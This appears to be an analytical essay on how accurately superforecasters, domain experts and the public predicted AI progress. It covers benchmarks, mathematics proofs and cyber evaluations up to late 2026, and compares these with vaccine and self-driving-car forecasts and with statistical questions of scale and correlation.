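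Superforecasters had also changed their minds more than the experts. In both the first and eighth surveys, the institute asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 to 7.89, while the experts' rose by 0.20 to 8.06.

The near-term forecasts from that survey look too low. The best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and all three groups expected it to reach between 3 and 3.5 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. That was above the public's median and close to the other two groups' medians, with more than seven months of the year left. Todd had forecast 6 hours and thought in October that this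 was on track.

The experts' two forecasts about time horizons are also hard to reconcile. A rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between April and December is a doubling about every seven months. A rise from 3.4 to 8 hours by 2030 is only one and a quarter doublings over at least three years, or more than two years per doubling. The median answers to two questions need not come from the same person, so no single expert may have believed both. As a group, though, the experts were forecasting an abrupt slowdown just after the end of 2026. The superforecasters' forecasts imply a milder slowdown, to a doubling every 10 to 20 months after 2026.

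It will take until at least 2028 to learn whether the superforecasters have overcorrected. The Forecasting Research Institute's next two surveys were about other subjects. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers catastrophes and cybercrime, and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers possible benefits.

### Open problems in mathematics

The recent forecasts that missed by the most years were about unsolved mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven of the hardest open questions, the Millennium Prize Problems, and offered $1 million for solving each. By the middle of 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. By then, several groups of forecasters had considered when AI might solve another.

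| Forecasters | When asked | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 AI researchers | December 2024 | AI solves an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind | About 2054 |
| 277 LEAP experts | August–September 2025 | AI solves a Millennium problem or substantially assists | 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| 61 Metaculus users | November 2025 | Anyone solves the next Millennium problem | September 2031 |
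| 230 Metaculus users | November 2025 | AI solves the next Millennium problem | 38% |
| 20 Metaculus users | November 2025 | An AI "operating independently" solves one, and a peer-reviewed journal publishes it | June 2035 |
| 21 Metaculus users | November 2025 | Anyone solves the Riemann hypothesis | December 2059 |

The researchers' forecast comes from a survey, cited by Todd, of people who had published at leading AI conferences. The LEAP figures are from *Wave 2* (2025). The Metaculus figures appeared together in 2025 on the page for *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), a question from a user of the site.

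In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution. It also reports that Alpöge announced the same day that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed.

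Alpöge wrote that he had found the proof "working with Claude" (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). He published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day using several proof-checkers.

The AI researchers' median was therefore about 28 years too late, and the Metaculus median for the Riemann hypothesis was 33 years too late. The second figure comes from only 21 forecasters, so it is weak evidence of what well-informed people believed. The forecast for the next problem, which drew more forecasters, was five years too late, and September 2026 was two years before the start of the range that held the middle half of that forecast. LEAP's experts had given a 10% chance to something that happened about a year after they answered, which on its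 own is only weak evidence against them.

#### How the questions may resolve

Some of these forecasts may still score well under the questions' resolution rules. LEAP's question resolves "yes" only if the Clay institute credibly reports a solution by AI, or by people who testify that AI gave substantial help. In the second case, most of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that the AI's contribution was original and important, and that the solution would probably have been impossible without it. Without a credible report, the question resolves "no".

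Clay waits at least two years after a solution is published before awarding a prize, and its only award so far took more than seven. A solution released in September 2026 could not win before September 2028. LEAP's question requires a report rather than a prize, so it could resolve "yes" by the end of 2027, but Clay may well have made no official statement by then. If it resolves "no", forecasters who expected Clay to be cautious would score well even if they had badly underestimated AI. Several panelists cited the waiting period as a reason for their low forecasts. It can explain a low forecast for 2027, but it is a much weaker justification for 20% by 2030.

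The Metaculus question about an independent AI is stricter still. Alpöge guided the search for the Riemann proof himself and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). That probably counts as substantial assistance but not as independent operation, and he released code instead of a journal article. The median forecast for this question, Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), had also moved later, from December 2033 with 14 forecasters to June 2035 with 20 by November 2025. With so few forecasters, a handful of new ones could have caused the change.

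#### Why so few people expected it

LEAP's panelists disagreed widely about whether AI would help solve a Millennium problem by 2030. A quarter of the experts gave it at least an even chance, and another quarter gave it 10% or less. Those with high forecasts pointed to the Olympiad gold medals and the rise in FrontierMath scores. Many also cited Google DeepMind's chief executive, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems.

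Panelists with low forecasts thought contest problems were a poor guide. An Olympiad problem can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, but a mathematician can spend a whole career on a Millennium problem without solving it. One expert wrote that current AI could apply known techniques but did not seem able to do creative mathematics "at all". Others thought AI would need an entirely new design.

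Many of them also relied on the historical record of one solution in 25 years. If solutions arrive at random at that rate, the chance of another is about 9% by the end of 2027 and 19% by the end of 2030, almost the same as the experts' medians of 10% and 20%. The match may be a coincidence, since panelists with high forecasts mostly ignored the record. Still, the median expert thought a solution with AI's help was about as likely as the historical rate alone implies for a solution by anyone.

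Superforecasters, experts and the public gave similar answers to this question, and so did the different kinds of expert. The specialists, AI researchers surveyed in December 2024, had one of the median forecasts furthest from the result. Todd expected faster progress than most people, but he gave only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had thought there might be a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

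## Do forecasters underestimate fast progress in every field?

The XPT's forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology, so they did not show a general tendency to underestimate fast progress. The Forecasting Research Institute has published results for two of the climate technology questions, both about 2024.

| Question for 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Result |
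|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, in million tonnes | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Hydrogen cost 67% more than the superforecasters expected and more than twice what the experts expected. Forecasts for carbon capture were too high by factors of 32 and 60. Two questions are too few to show that forecasters are too optimistic about clean energy, and solar power prices have mostly fallen faster than forecast.

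The superforecasters' greater caution made them less accurate than the experts on AI and more accurate on climate, which may help explain why the two groups did about equally well overall.

Cautious forecasts also worked well on most of the tournament's other questions. Individual forecasters failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Each group's median forecast was much more accurate than its typical member's, but still did not clearly beat the trend rule.

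### Metaculus's AI progress tournament

Within AI, too, the direction of the errors depends on what people are forecasting. In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions from Metaculus about AI progress over the next six months to more than six years, with cash prizes for accuracy. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) tested for bias using the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023.

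For each question, Prieto took Metaculus's combined forecast when the question closed and found the percentile at which the true value fell. If the forecasts were unbiased, the percentiles should spread evenly from 0 to 100. If most are above 50, the forecasters expected too little progress. Across all 69 questions, the spread was consistent with no bias, but the results differed by category.

| Category | Example | Forecasters' error |
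|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best score on a machine-learning test | Expected too little progress |
| Computing power | Processing power per dollar of the best chips | Expected too much |
| Publications | Number of new papers in a branch of machine learning | Expected too much |
| Economics | Stock-market value of technology companies | Expected slightly too much, but within the range of chance |

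Prieto notes that this is consistent with AI improving surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its effects on the wider world lag behind. But some of the other measures have little to do with AI capability. One tracked the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Another counted papers, and the number in any half-year depends heavily on conference deadlines. Pandemic shortages and demand from cryptocurrency miners had pushed up the price of chips, which probably explains the largest errors on computing power. The benchmark questions are the most relevant to capability, and on those the forecasters underestimated progress.

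Prieto looked for last-minute results like Minerva's among the biggest misses and found none, so they do not explain the errors. Forecasts that were too optimistic also tended to be far too optimistic, with the true value more often below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th.

Earlier Metaculus forecasts show no sign of the same problem. Prieto cites a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak evidence that forecasters had expected too much progress. He also checked 34 questions from late 2019 and early 2020, answered by top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts, and found no bias in either direction. These samples are small and mix benchmarks with other subjects. Still, if forecasters had always been too cautious about AI, the samples would probably show some trace of it.

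### Vaccines came early

The COVID-19 vaccines are the best-known recent case of a technology arriving sooner than forecasters expected. In May 2020 Good Judgment, a forecasting company that Tetlock co-founded, asked its superforecasters when the United States would have distributed enough approved doses to inoculate 25 million people. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, on 25 May they put the probability at 9% by the end of March 2021, 34% by the end of September 2021 and 63% by the end of March 2022. Linear interpolation between the last two figures gives even odds in early January 2022.

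At two doses per person, the threshold was 50 million doses. The US had distributed 49.9 million by 31 January 2021, according to TimesLIVE's *US distributes 49.9m doses of Covid-19 vaccines, administers 31.1 million shots* (2021), and 69.9 million two weeks later, according to VOA's *More Than 50 Million Doses of COVID-19 Vaccines Administered in US*. The superforecasters' midpoint was about eleven months too late. Their midpoint had been even later on 18 May, when they thought it slightly more likely than not that the doses would take until April 2022 or longer.

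Specialists were also too pessimistic about COVID-19 vaccines. Kane, Moyer and colleagues (2022), in *Relationship between lay and expert perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine development timelines*, surveyed 28 vaccine experts in June and July 2020. The experts' median estimate for when the public could get a vaccine was September or October 2021, while a sample of about 1,000 Americans said August. The vaccines reached the general public in late spring 2021. US officials had been talking about early 2021, but Carnegie Mellon University reported at the time that the experts' best case was summer 2021.

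So the experts had no advantage over the public here. The vaccine surveys asked about public availability, while Good Judgment asked about doses distributed, so comparing their results does not show whether the experts did better than the superforecasters.

### Self-driving cars came late

In 2014, a University of Michigan-Dearborn researcher surveyed 20 leading automotive experts. More than half expected cars with fail-safe automated freeway driving to be on the market by 2020, and cars that could do the same in cities by 2025 (*The road ahead*, 2014). Ford made a bolder promise on 16 August 2016, saying that within five years it would have a car with no steering wheel or pedals on the road for ride-hailing (Durbin, *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021*, 2016). It planned to build the cars in high volume (Fortune, 2016).

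The roboticist Rodney Brooks has kept a list of 20 such predictions that industry executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and Brooks counts all eighteen as failures in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026). By then Waymo, Google's sister company, was running taxis with nobody at the wheel in five US cities, but Brooks applies a strict standard and does not count them as fully self-driving because they can ask remote staff for help. By a looser standard, the 2014 experts were nearly right about cities but wrong about freeways.

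Partly in reaction to the executives' optimism, Brooks predicted in January 2018 that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. He conceded at the start of 2025 that Waymo's service in San Francisco looked and felt like one, though he again objected to the remote staff. If we set that objection aside, Brooks, a well-known sceptic, was about eight years too pessimistic about a technology that the industry had been far too optimistic about.

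The public expected a longer wait than the carmakers did. *When will most cars drive fully automatically?* (Bazilinskyy, Kyriakidis and De Winter, 2019) combined 15 surveys of 18,970 people in 128 countries, taken between 2014 and 2019. The median respondent expected most cars in their country to be able to drive themselves by 2030, which now looks much too early, as the carmakers' forecasts do.

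None of these people were superforecasters, and the executives had reason to impress investors. The self-driving record is therefore weak evidence about generalists, but it counts against the idea that people always underestimate AI. It also fits Prieto's contrast between fast progress on tests and slower effects on the world. The vaccines do not fit that contrast, because companies had to run trials, build factories and ship tens of millions of doses, and they still finished early. The revenue of AI developers in 2025 and 2026 does not fit it either, because it grew faster than almost anyone had predicted.

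### Which forecasts people remember

People still discuss the vaccine and self-driving forecasts because they were so wrong. These cases show that forecasters make large errors in both directions, but not how often. Suppose that 100 unbiased forecasts include five that predicted much too little progress and five that predicted much too much (invented numbers). A writer could use the first five to argue that technology keeps surprising the experts, or the other five to argue that the experts fall for hype.

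Accurate forecasts get less attention than failed ones. On 4 February 2020, when the world had about 25,000 reported cases of COVID-19, Good Judgment's forecasters gave a 77% chance that there would be more than 100,000 by 20 March. There were 266,000. A few months later, the same company's forecasters badly underestimated how soon vaccines would be available. Epoch AI found that the median forecasts of AI benchmarks for 2025 were mostly accurate, but these are also easy to leave out of a list of AI surprises.

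Older forecasts are a poor source of unselected cases. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* examines past forecasts made ten or more years ahead but draws few lessons from them, partly because many were too vague to score.

The best protection is to score every question in a set written before the answers were known, as Prieto did. Even then, the result depends on who wrote the questions. If Open Philanthropy had commissioned more questions about supercomputers and fewer about benchmarks, the same forecasters could have looked too optimistic about AI.

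### Four misses or one?

The superforecasters' four AI misses in the XPT are related, since the same advances in language models probably contributed to all of them. Statisticians allow for this by calculating how many independent questions a related set is worth. If the errors on n questions all have the same correlation ρ with each other, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they always move together, then for estimating the average error the set is worth

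n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent questions. With a correlation of 0.5, the four XPT questions are worth 4 ÷ 2.5 = 1.6 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8 they are worth 1.2. These correlations are guesses, but values in that range are plausible for benchmarks that the same models take in the same two years.

A well-calibrated forecaster would have a 0.8% chance of doing as badly as the superforecasters if the four results were independent. If all four reflected a single surprise, the chance would be closer to 9.7%, the average probability the superforecasters gave these outcomes, and their poor performance would not be shocking.

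Adding more benchmarks would not help much. As n grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand questions about the same period provide less information than two independent ones. The same problem affects Prieto's finding about benchmarks, because his statistical tests treat each question as independent. They therefore overstate how sure we can be that the difference between benchmarks and the other categories would last.

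Even when questions are independent, perfectly calibrated forecasts can get a mediocre score by chance. On 64 resolved yes-or-no AI questions, the combined forecasts of Metaculus users had a Brier score of 0.207, not much better than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always answering 50%. Metaculus simulated outcomes for these questions, assuming that the forecasts were perfectly calibrated and the outcomes were unrelated. Nearly a quarter of the simulated scores were worse than 0.207.

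### How many questions would it take?

One unexpected acceleration would push most AI results in a period above the forecasts, even if forecasters were unbiased. After adjusting for it, unbiased forecasters should guess too high about as often as too low, while biased forecasters would keep guessing too low. To tell whether forecasters are biased, we need to know how often results land above the median forecast in later, unrelated cases.

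Suppose that biased forecasters see 75% of results land above their median, and unbiased ones see 50%. We take 30 independent questions and conclude that there is a bias if at least 21 results land on the same side. The binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each possible count, shows that unbiased forecasters would fail this test about 4% of the time. The test would catch the biased forecasters about 80% of the time. The number of questions needed for this much reliability depends on the size of the bias:

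| Share of results above the median forecast | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | About 12 |
| 75% | About 30 |
| 60% | About 200 |

For AI, those questions would have to come from many different periods. If questions in the same period have a correlation of 0.5, each period supplies the equivalent of at most two independent questions, so 30 would take at least 15 periods. At one period a year, that would require 15 years of forecasts, and the tournaments and surveys since 2021 cover about five. An acceleration lasting several years would also make those periods partly dependent on each other. Forecasting records alone are unlikely to distinguish a moderate bias from one or two unexpected accelerations soon, but data on the models' capabilities can show directly whether progress sped up.

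## Were the missed advances real jumps?

Most data on AI capability are percentage scores, which can jump even when the underlying ability improves at a constant rate. Some of the advances that forecasters missed look much less sudden on another scale, but a few still look like jumps.

### Steady progress on a percentage scale

The logit scale rewrites a success rate p as

logit(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

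A success rate of 50% is 0 logits, 73% is 1, 88% is 2, and 27% is −1. Logits have no floor or ceiling, and each additional logit multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. In the invented example below, the best model's ability rises by 1.5 logits a year, which multiplies its odds of success by about 4.5 each year.

| Year | Ability in logits | Odds of success | Score | Straight-line forecast from the two previous scores |
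|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.9 | 0.02 | 2% | – |
| 1 | −2.4 | 0.09 | 8% | – |
| 2 | −0.9 | 0.41 | 29% | 15% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.84 | 65% | 50% |
| 4 | 2.1 | 8.23 | 89% | 100% |

A forecaster who draws a straight line through the first two scores predicts about 15% for year 2, and the actual score is nearly twice that. The next forecast is also too low, by 15 points. The forecast after that is too high, because the line reaches 100% and the model scores 89%. Extending a straight line through percentages underpredicts when scores are low and overpredicts when they are high.

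Real scores follow a similar curve. In data from Epoch AI on a set of mock mathematics exams, GPT-4 scored 1% with an ECI of 126, and OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, scored 31% with an ECI of 135. Three months later, the full version of o1 scored 73% with an ECI of 141. The exam score rose 42 percentage points over those 6 index points, but only 18 over the next 9, up to GPT-5. The fit is partly built in, because the index is calculated partly from these scores. Individual models also stray from the curve. At certain settings, Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3-mini both have an ECI of 138.6, but Opus 4.1 scored 40% on the exams and o3-mini scored 64%. A record on a single benchmark can therefore rise by more than 20 percentage points without any gain in general capability.

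The logit scale has its own weakness near 0% and 100%, where a small change in score becomes a large change in logits. Going from 1% to 2% on a 100-question test takes one more correct answer, but it is a gain of 0.7 logits, the same as going from 50% to 67%.

### Tasks with many steps

Long tasks can make steady progress look even more sudden. If a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and one failure ruins the attempt, then the chance of finishing is pⁿ. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Suppose models attempt a 32-step task and halve their error rate on each step every year (the success rates are invented).

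| Year | Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 90% | 3% |
| 2 | 95% | 19% |
| 3 | 97.5% | 44% |
| 4 | 98.75% | 67% |

In the first year the models make half as many errors but still almost never finish the task. A straight line through the first two results predicts a 7% completion rate for year 2, but the formula gives 19%. The formula is only a rough guide, because real AI agents can often notice a mistake and try again, and some steps are much harder than others. AISI also publishes the average number of steps each model completes, which can rise for a long time before any model finishes the task.

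### The debate over emergent abilities

AI researchers argued about a version of this problem in 2022 and 2023. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. The paper collected dozens of examples. On MMLU, the exam benchmark used in both forecasting tournaments, models trained with less than a certain amount of computing did no better than guessing, while models trained with much more did far better.

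In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that much of the suddenness came from the scoring. A model scored on exact answers gets credit for a five-digit number only if every digit is right, as in a task where it must complete five steps without an error. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct answers, scores for the same answers rose smoothly with model size. Larger sets of test questions also showed that small models sometimes solved problems that had seemed beyond them. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

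Later work found that scoring was only part of the explanation. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng, Dong and colleagues, 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text during training. On several benchmarks, including MMLU, models did about as well as guessing until their text prediction passed a certain quality, and then improved, even under scoring rules that gave partial credit. But OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a successful forecast of GPT-4's performance on a set of programming problems, based on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power.

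OpenAI could make that forecast because it had a fine-grained measure and a series of smaller models to test. Hypermind's forecasters in 2021 had neither, though they knew the percentage of MATH problems that the best public model had solved. Finding a smooth trend years later, in data unpublished at the time, does not show that the original forecast was careless.

### Choosing a scale

The logit scale is also a choice, and the same progress looks different on other scales. In the first table above, the model's ability rises steadily in logits because the example assumes it does. In odds, the model gains more in the last year than in all the earlier years combined. In percentage points, its progress speeds up and then slows down. None of these scales is the true one, just as a pupil who gets six answers right is not 50% better at mathematics than one who gets four.

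The size of a jump in time horizon also depends on the scale. METR estimated 50% time horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6. That increase is larger than all earlier progress combined when measured in minutes, but it is only 1.3 doublings, which is a good result and not the largest advance in history. The ECI's scale depends on the S-shaped curve it assumes, and some of its apparent acceleration in 2024 could come from newer benchmarks that separate reasoning models more sharply.

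How many months ahead of trend a model is depends on the scale, because people extend a trend as a straight line, and a line that is straight on one scale can be curved on another. The scale doesn't affect which of two models scored higher or when a model first reached a given score.

A forecaster doesn't need a true scale. They can choose one on which past progress was regular, commit to it before the next results arrive, and check whether it keeps working. But a short record can look regular on several scales. Two points lie on a straight line on any scale, and the forecasts for the third point can differ by a factor of two, as 15% and 29% do in the example.

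In the comments on *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a post about past technologies, one reader argued that anyone can make an advance look continuous with enough hindsight and enough variables to choose from. The reader thought it more useful to ask whether the advance was sudden for the people who had to make decisions about it. For forecasters, this means judging a jump against what they could have known at the time.

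### Jumps in older technologies

AI Impacts used a fixed method to study how often progress in past technologies departed from its trend. The researchers collected possible jumps from their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public, for which they offered a bounty. For each one, they looked for a measurable quantity with historical data, such as the length of the longest bridge, and measured its jumps by how many years of progress at the previous rate they equalled. They examined 38 trends this way.

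| | Jumps of at least 10 years | Jumps of at least 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Number found | 88 | 39 |
| Number judged robust | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 of 38 | 15 of 38 |
| Trends with at least one robust jump | 16 of 38 | 12 of 38 |

Ten events produced the 14 large robust jumps, since one event can affect several trends. The clearest jump came from nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives went from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

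Others were steady trends that crossed a threshold. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. But Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, points out that aeroplanes had been getting faster for years without being able to fly that far. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane could match the average speed of a record-breaking liner of 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. By the time aeroplanes could fly that far, they were much faster than ships, so the record for crossing the Atlantic jumped.

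Grace thinks people could have predicted the similar jump that intercontinental missiles caused in the speed record for crossing the Atlantic. An unpowered missile has to travel at thousands of miles an hour to cover that distance, so anyone following rocket development could have seen that the record would leap once a missile made the crossing, but someone following only the record would have had no warning.

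Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should also raise the expected pace of later progress.

The AI Impacts study cannot show how common jumps are in technology generally, because its researchers went looking for them. AI Impacts calls its figures a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* avoids some of this selection by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. Its author judged that 12 of them, or 24%, had a big jump, and guessed that about four would pass AI Impacts' test for a large, robust jump. But the author based these judgements mostly on encyclopedia entries. A contributor to the AI Impacts study replied that, of the eight technologies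 both projects covered, the author had rated seven as plausible big jumps, while AI Impacts had found jumps in only three.

Neither of the AI trends in the study jumped ten years ahead of trend. The ratings of the best chess programs rose so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a point four years ahead stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that won a major image-recognition contest in 2012 and started the deep learning boom, was also only a few years ahead, though the contest had just two earlier years of results to compare it with. An AI model only two years ahead of trend would make most of today's forecasts badly wrong, but AI Impacts would not count it as a jump because it falls short of ten years.

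### Claude Mythos Preview

The better documented of two apparent jumps in AI hacking ability in 2026 came with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch AI estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of trend, based on about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can exploit software flaws. Epoch AI put GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from the same period, about three months ahead of the same trend, with a 90% interval of one to five months.

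Some people doubted the jump because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 scored about the same on several benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, some of those results came from an early version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5, and some of the benchmarks were nearly saturated. The gap became clear on newer, harder benchmarks.

AISI's results also put Mythos Preview above trend. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the time horizon for hacking tasks was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially beat both trends. But AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the size of the gap can't be measured, because the test suite had only six tasks of eight hours or longer and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

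The gain was larger on long tasks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes "continued improvement" on single challenges and "significant improvement" on attacks with many steps. We would expect this pattern if models were becoming steadily more reliable at each step. A later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be chance.

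There is much less evidence of a jump in finding flaws than in exploiting them. Reports of serious flaws from 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had already examined.

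The blogger thezvi argued in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos did not break the trend, given its size and the time that had passed. On this view, the break was in Anthropic's ability to build a larger model. That may be right, but it would not have helped a forecaster who knew only the earlier scores and dates.

On METR's software tasks, Mythos Preview was only slightly above the existing trend. AISI calculated that METR's 80% time horizon had been doubling every 4.2 months since late 2024, and that including Mythos Preview shortens the doubling time to 4.0 months. In exploiting software flaws, Mythos Preview probably jumped several months ahead of a trend that was already getting steeper. In the spring of 2026, AISI could not tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

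### AISI's hardest network test

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder simulated network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had broken into it in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never had. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gave the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected the test to last much longer.

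The conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that, according to AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computing power or different instructions.

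A model that goes from failing every trial to passing every trial may have improved less than the change suggests. At the usual 95% level, twelve failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate as high as 22%, and twelve successes in a row with a rate as low as 78%. On a task with 32 equally hard steps, raising the model's reliability on each step from about 95% to 99% could move its success rate from 22% to 78%.

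Tests with finer scoring show what changed between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, compares the two on CyScenarioBench, which consists of complete attack scenarios, and on FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware. The last column converts Irregular's percentages into logits.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in logits |
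|---|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% | 1.4 |
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% | 2.3 |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% | 0.9 |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% | 1.1 |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% | – |

These are large gains, but GPT-5.6 Sol already had some offensive security ability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that it had solved 7 of the 11 CyScenarioBench scenarios at least once, but had clear limitations against well-protected targets. Zero Energy was such a target, so AISI's result doesn't show the older model's partial ability.

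GPT-5.6 Sol was also not the strongest earlier model. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had scored 36.7% on CyScenarioBench in June, according to Epoch AI. If that score is comparable with Irregular's later ones, GPT-6 Astra beat the best earlier model by 0.9 logits instead of 1.4. AISI has so far tested only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, so there is no published evidence on whether Mythos 5 could have solved it.

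The pass rate also doesn't capture progress between the two newer models, because both succeeded in all their completed runs. The median time fell from 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra to 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, and the median cost fell from $429 to $168.

Zero Energy is therefore best described as a threshold crossed through fast progress. AISI had never used the test before, so there is no earlier trend to measure a jump against. But Thesis9 reports that AISI has repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026 and sees no sign that the acceleration is slowing, so Mythos Preview is more likely to be the start of a steeper trend than a one-off.

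### Which kind of miss was each?

Converting benchmark forecasts and results to logits distinguishes errors about the pace of progress from apparent jumps created by the percentage scale. The figures below are averages over each period.

| Forecast | Expected gain per year | Actual gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind on MATH, from August 2021 to June 2025 | 0.7 logits | 1.6 logits (to January 2025) |
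| Hypermind on MMLU, from June 2022 to June 2023 | 0.2 logits | 1.1 logits |
| LEAP experts on FrontierMath, from August 2025 to the end of 2030 | 0.4 logits | About 3.5 logits (to September 2026) |

On MATH, steady progress of 1.6 logits a year would have raised the record from 6.9% to about 23% by June 2022. Google's Minerva reached 50.3%, roughly nine months ahead of that line. A year later, the record was only about three months ahead of it. Minerva was therefore a jump in level, but it mostly brought later progress forward. The forecasters made a larger mistake about the slope, expecting less than half the actual pace over the whole period. The line is based on results that nobody had in 2021, so it describes the error but doesn't prove that they could have avoided it.

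The MMLU forecast for 2023 was also too low, mainly because the forecasters expected very little progress. A single model, GPT-4, set the record that year, so the scores alone cannot show whether the pace of progress had changed permanently.

The FrontierMath miss is harder to blame on percentages. Epoch AI measured 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025, up from a record of 2% the previous November. Even a straight line through those two scores would have reached 75% around the end of 2026, but LEAP's experts predicted 75% for 2030. Recent scores may have confused them. OpenAI had reported about 25% for o3 in December 2024, which made the next eight months look almost flat, but Epoch AI measured only 10% for the version OpenAI released in April. Either way, the experts' forecast required a sharp slowdown that did not happen, so they underestimated the rate of progress.

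LEAP's forecasts of the 80% time horizon implied that it would double about every seven months during 2026, although METR's results already pointed to a doubling every 4.2 months.

Winning Olympiad gold meant crossing a threshold, but it required no jump in capability. In July 2024, a year before AI reached gold, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points on that year's exam, one point below gold, although they took up to three days on some problems. The superforecasters made their prediction in 2022 and could not have known this, but by the summer of 2024 their forecast of 2035 was clearly out of line with the evidence.

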